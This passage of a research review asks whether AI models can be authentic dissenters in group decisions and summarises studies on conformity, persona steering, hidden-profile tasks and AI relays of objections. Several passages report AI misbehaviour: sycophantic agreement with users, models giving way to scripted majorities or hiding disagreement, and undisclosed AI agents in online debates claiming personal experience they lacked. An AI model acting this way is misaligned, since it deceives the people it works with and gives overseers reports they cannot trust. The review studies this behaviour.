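- Someone has told the model to object and has hidden this from the group.

### Evidence that a model has a view of its own

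Philosophers have no agreed theory of belief (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026), and they dispute whether AI systems can have beliefs. Researchers can still ask whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, as if they all came from a single opinion.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers to different prompts reflect a single degree of belief, using 500 cases in each of three settings. In one setting, the model read about a patient who might have kidney disease, and 16 different prompts asked for the probability of disease, a decision about testing, or a choice about a bet. They inferred one degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were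 much less predictable.

Models seem less settled on contested questions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and other disputed questions, five times each, and then asked reworded versions. They dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. These models are now well behind the best ones, which may be more consistent.

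Telling a model to play a part usually changes what it says more than what it internally represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models answer as historical figures such as Darwin, and trained a separate detector to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a true or a false statement. Prompting alone made the models speak consistently as the character, but the detector still mostly classified the character's outdated beliefs as false.

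In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct method called persona steering. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity to push it towards a role such as Skeptic, Judge or Devil's Advocate. They gave it philosophy questions in which the user stated an opinion and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched that opinion. All three roles made two models less inclined to pick the user's answer.

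In one example, the user wrote as John Locke and argued that all knowledge comes from experience. Without steering, the model flattered him and agreed. When steered towards the Skeptic, it replied, "I must respectfully disagree with your complete dismissal of innate knowledge." But when it had to choose between the two answers, its recorded choice was the same as without steering. Someone who read only the reply would have thought the model had changed its position.

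Kelkar and colleagues offer this single example only to illustrate phrasing. Steering did change some answers. On one model, Gemma 2 27B, it lowered the share of answers that matched the user's opinion by about 9 percentage points, from 59.7 percent. On the other model, steering in random directions also tended to reduce agreement, so part of the effect there may have come from disturbing the model rather than from the role. The example is still a warning that a model can sound sceptical without changing its answer.

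### Agents that give way to a majority

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for the reverse, a model that agrees in its output while something inside it still indicates disagreement. They used questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid.

The experiment had three steps:

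1. The model, acting as one agent in a group, answered alone. Only questions that it got right went forward.
2. Scripted agents, playing the part of Asch's confederates, all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. The model answered again. Just as it began to do so, Ni and Zou read its internal activity with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns that activity into a ranking of the words the model is ready to produce. They checked whether the unspoken middle step, Spain, was among the top 100.

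The table shows the results with three scripted agents. The score is how often the original middle step reached the top 100, minus how often an unrelated one did. A score of 0 means no trace of the original step, and 1 would mean it was always in the top 100. For the last two columns, Ni and Zou hid the model's first answer from it before it answered again.

| Model | Gave in | Score when it gave in | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score when it gave in, first answer hidden |
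|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models clearly kept a trace of the premise they had abandoned, and the fourth did so once its first answer was hidden. So a model can work out the start of the right answer while giving the wrong one. In the two Qwen models, Ni and Zou sometimes restored the original answer by strengthening the signal for the original middle step. This worked in 41 percent of trials on the smaller model and 19 percent on the larger, compared with 8 and 9 percent when they strengthened an unrelated signal. It had no effect in the other two models, and Ni and Zou chose the best strength after seeing the results.

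Ni and Zou call what they found "a represented premise, not a belief", and their caution is justified. A person who says "Rome" may still think of Spain when she hears "Sagrada Familia", because she associates the two. On average, models that gave in also showed traces of the middle step behind the majority's answer (Italy, in this example), so it isn't possible to tell from the readings which of the two a model accepted. The result also depends on counting the top 100 words, since counting only the top ten lowered the score to 0.12 for the smaller Qwen model and to zero for the others. All four models are small by current standards, and the questions had short factual answers, unlike the question of whether a business plan is sound.

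Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite mismatch in *Believed but Not Said*. They planted agents that kept repeating a false claim, and the other agents often accepted the claim when asked privately but seldom endorsed it in the discussion. Together, the two studies suggest that what a model says in a group is a poor guide to what it would answer alone.

### Independence, speaking up, persistence, cost and openness

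A model can reach its view independently if the members ask for its assessment before they reveal their own. Otherwise it may adopt theirs. Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend before a judge. The models often switched sides when they read a description of a judge who would disagree with them, and rarely switched without one. Ten copies of one model also aren't ten independent critics, because they share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes.

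A model told to object hasn't chosen to do so. One that objects unasked comes closer to authentic dissent, though its developers have shaped when it will object. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, they should disagree with experts when they have good reason and point out things people may not want to hear. They should also be wary of promoting their own views and, by default, not volunteer political opinions. Such a model might object to a budget but not volunteer its view on a referendum. Models without that training may hold back more generally. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents that still gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in only 62 percent of their turns.

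A model's persistence reveals little if it was told to keep objecting, and more if nobody told it to maintain its position. Sturgeon and colleagues had models assert a claim and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Models lightly trained to play a historical character maintained the character's false beliefs 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true statements the character would also have accepted.

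A model has no promotion or anything else to lose by dissenting, so it can't show the courage that made dissenters more persuasive in Baron and Bellman's jury study. But models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. In Kelkar and colleagues' tests, one model chose the user's side 84 percent of the time on the philosophy questions before they steered it. An unprompted objection from such a model goes against its usual tendency, so it deserves some weight as a weak substitute for courage.

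Models look worst on openness to persuasion. A model told to keep objecting can't concede even to a good answer, but one that is allowed to concede may do so for no good reason. In *Silent Dissent*, the scripted agents repeated an answer without arguing for it, yet hiding a model's own earlier answer raised its rate of giving in from 8 to 89 percent. So when a model drops an objection, the group may not have dealt with it.

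### Performance or something close to a view

*Authentic Dissent*, Product on Purpose's documentation for an AI tool that checks groups for suppressed disagreement, takes the strictest position against models as dissenters. It holds that an AI "cannot be the dissent" because anything a model argues against a plan is constructed. It says a model has no stake in the outcome and no conviction, so its disagreement is always a performance. Some evidence supports this view. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models' beliefs depend much more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to role-play.

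However, the argument relies on Nemeth's research, which did not compare people with machines. Her results support scepticism about a model told to object, but treating a model's unprompted assessment as the same as an ordered objection assumes the conclusion.

Others think a trained disposition is close enough to a view. On some theories, believing something means being disposed to act and speak as if it were true, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the workable versions imply that some AI systems built on language models have beliefs and desires. Anthropic's constitution relies on a similar idea when it separates sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. That distinction makes sense only if a model also has a first-person view to assert. A counterargument requested by a user is performative, so the model isn't lying when it writes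 one.

The main disagreement is over whether belief requires anything beyond dispositions, such as a feeling of conviction. Under theories that require such a feeling, a model without feelings has no beliefs, however consistent its answers. No experiment described here can settle the question. But people's candour also comes partly from their upbringing, so a disposition is not fake just because training produced it.

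A better objection is that the trainer chooses the model's disposition. When Sturgeon and colleagues used a deeper form of character training, the larger of their two models defended its character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time. Training can therefore make a model stand by false claims, so a group that relies on a model's conviction is relying partly on the company that trained it.

A third position is that only the audience's perception matters. Nemeth's "authentic" dissenter was following a script and still had the effect, so a model could presumably have the same effect if people thought it was sincere. This is probably right about the effect on listeners, but it is an awkward account of authenticity, because it makes the most authentic critic whichever one deceives people best.

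### A model that objects whatever it thinks

A language model told to disagree is an assigned dissenter. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a typical set of instructions for a model working with a group that is choosing between job applicants. The model has to identify the group's favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. It is not asked which applicant it would choose.

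A language model told to disagree may not have a choice of its own to report. In one of Ni and Zou's checks, a coordinator told the models to give a certain answer regardless of what they believed. They obeyed nearly every time, and in three of the four models the original middle step had almost disappeared. Ni and Zou point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model has no view. But a model doesn't need to work out its own answer when someone has supplied one.

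A language model told to disagree is an extreme case of the habitual contrarian. It objects to every plan, so the group can learn only from its arguments, which may be good. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) suggests models for the job partly because people often struggle to argue for what they don't believe. Carro and colleagues had models debate, and another model that compared their arguments rated those that went against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant. But the debaters won more often when they argued for their own view. The judge, also a model, tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it, so the debaters may have won partly because it already agreed with them.

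### A model that disagrees on its own assessment

A capable language model comes reasonably close to being an authentic dissenter. The strongest case for calling it one is that it can have a consistent view, reach it before hearing the group's, and state it without being told to object. But it risks nothing personally by disagreeing, and it may give in too easily. By the definition used so far, its dissent is authentic only if the other members think it believes what it says, and some of them won't.

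How members word the question matters a lot, because "What is wrong with this plan?" assigns the model to object, while "Should we do this?" leaves it free to approve. A group could also test the model by giving it some plans known to be sound and others known to be flawed. If it objects mostly to the flawed ones, its objections are evidence that a plan is flawed, whether or not it believes them.

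### A model that relays someone's objection

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, built a system that let a junior member send a private objection to a model, which reworded it and posted it as its own. The model also posted counterarguments it had generated itself, so that nobody could tell which ones came from the junior member. The junior member's dissent is authentic at the source because it belongs to a person, but whether it stays authentic depends on what the others are told.

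Disguising a junior member's objection as the AI's worked against the junior it was meant to protect. Senior members discounted the messages, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior complained that the model had put the idea too formally, and another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. The group treated a real objection as a constructed one. Labelling it as a member's anonymous view would show that someone in the group held it, but with one junior and three seniors in each group, everybody would probably guess who sent it.

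### A model whose role is hidden

A hidden contrarian might have much the same effect on a group as a sincere dissenter, because members would believe that somebody had considered the plan and disagreed. It is still assigned dissent, and the group has been deceived about it. The deception needn't involve posing as a human. The instructions for the job applicant task tell the model not to mention what type of intervention it is making, so people could know that they were talking to an AI without knowing that it had orders to oppose them. (They may have learned this in some other way.)

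Hiding the role misleads members, who will reasonably count the objection as an independent judgement when it is the product of an instruction. The objection also can't be defended as performative under Anthropic's distinction between sincere and performative assertions, because an assertion is performative only if both sides know that it is. Anthropic's constitution treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

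Nemeth's experiments also used concealment, but their participants had signed up for a study. An ethics board approved *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment on AI systems with secret incentives, and the researchers told participants about the incentives afterwards. A committee at work has none of these protections. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments that undisclosed AI agents posted in online debates during a field experiment that was later discontinued. The agents took an opposing stance in 93.3 percent of the comments and appealed to personal experience, which they did not have, in 64.7 percent.

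Better decisions don't justify hiding a contrarian model's role, because the group could get the same arguments from a model whose role everyone knew. Concealment gives the members a false belief about where the arguments came from. It also gives whoever writes the instructions a secret say in the decision, since that person chooses which plans the model attacks. The members can't question that person's motives and may not notice the influence. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that agents with no special role could shift what a group agreed on, and that the result might look much like an ordinary consensus. If the members discover the model's hidden role, the next colleague who really disagrees may have to persuade them that nobody told her to.

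## What the human findings predict for AI given a contrarian role, and the tests so far

Groups can use a contrarian model whether or not it counts as sincere. The research on human groups supports four predictions about what will happen when they do:

- An AI that disagrees with a unanimous majority should make it easier for a person to disagree too, even if nobody thinks the AI is sincere.
- An AI that everyone knows has orders to object should lead people to defend their view more than to think openly.
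- An AI critic that knows nothing new should help little when the relevant facts are scattered among the members.
- An AI should be able to voice a real member's minority view at less personal cost to that member.

Most of the experiments so far tested something close to one of these predictions and not the prediction itself.

### An AI ally against a unanimous majority

Human allies reduced conformity even when they were wrong or could hardly see the lines. Just breaking the majority's unanimity can therefore reduce conformity, and a machine could do that too. But more credible allies reduced it further, so a machine that people trust less than a person should have a weaker effect.

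*Adults still can't resist* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports roughly this pattern for a social robot in Asch's line task. When the majority was wrong and the robot gave the right answer, participants conformed less and answered more accurately, though the effect was weaker than with a human dissenter. A robot that gave a different wrong answer also reduced conformity, but did not make participants more accurate. They seem to have moved from the majority's answer to another wrong one, as many of Asch's participants did when the dissenter gave a compromise answer. When the robot sided with the majority, it could also add to the pressure to conform.

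Ballot's master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Advocatus DiaBOTli*, tested a software agent instead of a robot. In a preregistered online experiment, 94 people answered questions alongside a majority of confederates and an agent that either agreed with the majority or dissented. The dissenting agent reduced conformity moderately. Ballot had expected the effect to depend on people's attitudes to AI but found no such dependence, though 94 people is a small sample for detecting one.

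Neither experiment varied whether participants thought someone had told the machine to dissent, so the results support the prediction about AI allies in general more than the claim that insincere allies work. Participants may also have treated the machine's answer as a kind of measurement, in which case it gave them evidence as well as social support.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested the effect of an ally on a language model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy that it could answer correctly alone. Before it answered, it read statements from three other models that all argued for the same wrong answer. In other versions, one of the three gave the right answer, with a good argument, a weak argument or no argument. The table shows how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

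| Where the other models' statements appeared | No dissenter | Dissenter with a good argument | Dissenter with a weak argument | Dissenter with no argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 75.75% | 5.25% | 13.75% | 13.25% |
| As the model's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 24.5% | 44.25% | 34.75% |
| As the output of a tool | 97.75% | 44.25% | 67.5% | 55.25% |

An objection with no argument gave about 80 to 90 percent of the benefit of an argued one. In two of the three versions it worked better than a weakly argued objection, so a half-hearted devil's advocate may help less than one who objects without giving reasons.

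Unanimity mattered most when the other models' statements appeared in the user's message. With four other models, the error rate stayed below 13 percent if at least one of them was right and rose to 80.25 percent if all four were wrong. Asch's participants behaved in much the same way. When the statements appeared as the model's own earlier replies, the error rate reached 60.25 percent with only three of the four models wrong.

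These dissenters were always right, and the model could already answer the questions correctly. The experiment therefore shows that an ally can free a model to give an answer it already has, but not that a bare objection would help with a question that the model, or a committee, can't yet answer.

### An assigned AI critic and cognitive bolstering

In Nemeth's research, people bolstered their original views more in response to devil's advocates than to sincere dissenters. An AI told to object should have a similar effect, perhaps a stronger one, because people can attribute everything it says against the plan to its instructions.

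A direct test would have people list their thoughts after reading the same objection from an AI told to object, an AI that reached its own assessment, and a human who disagreed. The studies in this section measured revisions, opinions, and ratings of the critic, which give only indirect evidence. None ran the direct test or measured bolstering.

In an early experiment from 2024, Chiang and colleagues had an AI devil's advocate challenge the conclusions of teams that were predicting risks. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, the AI made teams examine the information more carefully and improved their decisions under some conditions. This is evidence that an AI critic can be useful, as the older research showed for human critics, but it doesn't show whether a sincere critic would have been better.

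The 2026 study that describes Chiang's work asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their own work, 15 followed written steps for thinking about people who might object, and 15 received objections from an AI. The researchers told the last group that the objections came from an AI, and they gave it an adversarial tone. The AI posted four objections, let the student mark which were useful, and then posted four more.

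| Average per student | Reviewed own work | Followed written steps | Faced the AI critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Said they had reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

Five students who faced the AI critic rewrote ideas, compared with one of those who followed the written steps and none of those who reviewed their own work. One student in the AI group had proposed software that would automatically merge duplicate complaints. The AI objected that residents might feel the city didn't value their reports, so the student changed the design to add each resident's name to the existing complaint.

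But the written steps also led students to edit and reconsider their ideas, and neither measure differed reliably between the steps and the AI. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from thinking about who might object, which needs no critic. There were also signs of defensiveness, as 11 of the 15 students used an option to mark ideas that they didn't want the AI to criticise any further. Several said they felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the AI. If its objections were easier to answer than those of real residents, that confidence was partly mistaken.

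Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, put 45 science and engineering students into groups of three and added three AI participants with different ethical outlooks. One emphasized people at the margins, another duties and principles, and the third practicality. The groups discussed a fictional contact lens that records its wearer's memories. In private ratings afterwards, the students scored the human members higher than every AI on contribution, diversity of perspective and influence on their thinking.

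This is weak evidence that people do less fresh thinking when a machine disagrees with them, because nobody had told the AIs to dissent, and the students' main complaint was that the AIs agreed too readily and rarely challenged anyone. The students also judged the AIs more harshly than they would have judged people. When the AI playing a social welfare student suggested putting an LED in the lens, one student trusted it less, but said the same mistake by a human welfare student would have been understandable.

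One student's comment goes against the prediction. One of the AIs kept raising the problems of marginalised people, so the student began to look for solutions and wonder whether that character would be satisfied with them. The student knew it was an AI playing a part, but still tried to answer its concern instead of dismissing it. A single remark can't show how common this reaction is.

The closest thing to evidence of bolstering comes from Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, in which 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed policy questions and factual claims with three AI agents. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them. For others, one disagreed and two agreed, or one disagreed at first and the other two later joined it. Participants reported their opinions before the discussion and after each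 of four rounds.

Some participants said afterwards that agents who sounded repetitive or scripted seemed to be putting coordinated pressure on them, and that this made them hold their original opinion more firmly. When only one agent disagreed, some participants dismissed the agents who agreed with them as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter more independent. These comments fit Nemeth's view that people react to why they think a critic is objecting. However, the comments are participants' own explanations, and Lee and Lee did not vary whether the agents seemed scripted. Other participants strengthened their view after checking the agents' claims, which isn't bolstering if the claims were poor.

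On factual questions, people changed their opinions least, and most slowly, when one agent disagreed with them and two agreed. Lee and Lee think the lone dissenter encouraged people to deliberate. A simpler explanation is that people with two agents on their side had less reason to change their minds.

### An AI without new facts

In a hidden-profile task, an AI critic, like a human advocate with no new facts, can't supply the missing information, but its questions might prompt members to share it.

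Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested whether questions were enough, using an AI facilitator instead of a critic. They put 1,475 people into 281 groups of five and gave each group ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With each good fact counted as +1 and each bad fact as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers divided the facts so that each member saw Myloria ahead, with 3 points to Eldoron's 1 or 2.

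Some groups had no help, some read a message encouraging them to share what they knew, and some had a human facilitator. The rest had an AI facilitator, GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. It had no facts about the cities. Its job was to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons.

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the AI, compared with 39 percent of those without help. One reason may be that the AI often called on quiet members by name, which the human facilitators did much less often.

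The extra facts did not lead to better choices. Eldoron was chosen by 23 percent of the groups with the AI, 30 percent with a human facilitator, 21 percent with the message and 31 percent with no help, and these differences could easily be chance. If the groups had added up the facts they mentioned, 63 percent of those with the AI would have chosen Eldoron, so many groups had enough information to choose it but didn't weigh the facts that way. Their choices followed the facts about Myloria, the early favourite, more closely than the facts about Eldoron.

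This partly supports the prediction, because an outsider with no facts made no reliable difference to the decision. It also suggests that a critic could help by challenging the weight a group gives its favourite, which a neutral facilitator doesn't do. Klocke's experiment with human groups is consistent with this, because taking unwelcome facts seriously mattered more than mentioning many facts.

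Groups of AI agents have the same difficulty. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and tested 15 models on it. When several copies of a model each held some of the facts and discussed the task, they were right 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for a single copy with all the facts.

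In one task, four agents have to choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City and a tunnel to East Town, and that both places are well prepared. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. They must combine these facts to see that North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the best choice. If the agent who knows about the river were told to attack the bridge plan, it could mention the high river but couldn't know that the water was about to rise.

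Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. The table shows how often people and GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly.

| | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Scattered facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, without discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both, but neither did as well as individuals who had all the facts. The gap between 30.1 and 80.7 percent on the full set probably exaggerates the problem a little. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. The models tested are also no longer the best available.

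Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, studied what happens when agents keep disagreement to themselves. They compared what each agent said in the discussion with what the same agent answered in a separate, private query. Their theory of when a team can recover from a wrong majority uses three rates:

- c, the withholding rate, is how often an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's gives the majority's answer in public.
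- a, the internalisation rate, is how often an agent that does this then gives the majority's answer in private too.
- γ, the net correction rate, is how often agents that see disagreement change from wrong to right, minus how often they change from right to wrong.

Suppose nearly all the agents are wrong and a few are right. In each round, the group of right agents shrinks in proportion to ca, because some of them hide their answer and then lose it, and grows in proportion to (1 − c)γ, because those that speak up lead others to correct themselves. The right answer spreads if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, or equivalently if c is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55, so the team can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55 percent of the time.

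Across nine models, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above this threshold. The pattern also appeared on HiddenBench and a set of medical cases, but was unclear on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

The researchers then made agents built on four models either always hide or always voice their disagreement. Always hiding it almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Always voicing it increased the gain only in GPT-4o-mini, because agents built on the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

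Telling AI agents to speak up helps when one of them is hiding a different answer, but it can't create the evidence for a better one. In the main task, the researchers gave some agents enough evidence to solve the problem alone, so their dissent came with useful facts. A contrarian model that has read only what everyone else has can't add such facts. The researchers also found that models that reason at length before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. A critic that asks the others for contrary evidence may therefore do more good than one that argues against their answer.

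### An AI that speaks for a minority

Colleagues may dislike a persistent dissenter, so an AI seems a good way to raise an objection that a junior member is afraid to make. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposed a private relay for minority members' objections, like the one Lee and colleagues built. Its designers expected the relay to increase psychological safety, the feeling that one can disagree without being punished.

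Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, began with a simpler system where the AI raised only its own counterarguments. They put 48 people in South Korea into 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, though everyone was paid the same in the end. The instructions encouraged seniors to prefer a safe choice, such as promoting an employee with a long record, and the junior to prefer a bolder one. Each group made one decision without AI and another in which GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

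Juniors and seniors were both more satisfied when the AI took part. On a scale of 1 to 7, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.92 to 4.68, and with the outcome from 4.08 to 4.96. Their psychological safety rose from 3.67 to 4.08, but this could easily be chance.

Lee and colleagues added the private relay in their 2026 experiment, which had 96 people in 24 groups. Every group worked once without AI and once with it, in varying order. Half the groups had an AI that raised only its own counterarguments, and the other half had one that also relayed the junior's objections. Only the junior knew about the relay. The table shows juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

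| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors who used the relay felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied, and the drop in safety was statistically significant. They typed more than juniors without AI, an average of 709 characters against 578, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

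The two studies probably overlap. Juniors who faced only the AI's own counterarguments have the same average psychological safety in both (mean 4.08, standard deviation 2.15), and their ratings of the outcome also match. The 2025 groups therefore seem to be half of the 2026 sample, so the benefit of the counterarguments shouldn't count as two separate findings. If the samples do overlap, the other juniors averaged about 4.83 without AI, and the relay lowered their sense of safety by more than the table suggests.

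Part of the explanation is that seniors paid little attention to the AI. Juniors who used the relay watched colleagues ignore their objections and could not defend them without revealing whose they were, whereas a junior who speaks up and loses the argument at least knows that colleagues heard a person object. One said that this had been "a little intimidating", after expecting the AI to get the idea more recognition. The relay was also awkward to use because the AI spoke only every eight turns, so an objection could arrive after the discussion had moved on, and because juniors had to follow the group while deciding what to tell the AI.

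The AI did not give juniors much more power either. Across the whole study, the groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. One participant said that if the outcome was going to be the same, the group might as well decide without the AI.

The AI's own counterarguments seem to have helped juniors by giving them an ally. One junior said that because the AI also dissented, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out." The AI didn't have to speak for anyone to have this effect, and less can go wrong when it doesn't, because juniors can still object in person and answer the replies.

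These findings come from only 12 juniors who used the relay, and the researchers had assigned them their opinions. Someone with a real worry about a real decision might value the protection more, or might mind even more when colleagues ignored the message. The ratings also measure how safe juniors felt, not whether dissenting harmed them. A better test of that harm would compare how colleagues treat someone after an open objection and after the same objection made through an AI, for example whether they award the bonus.
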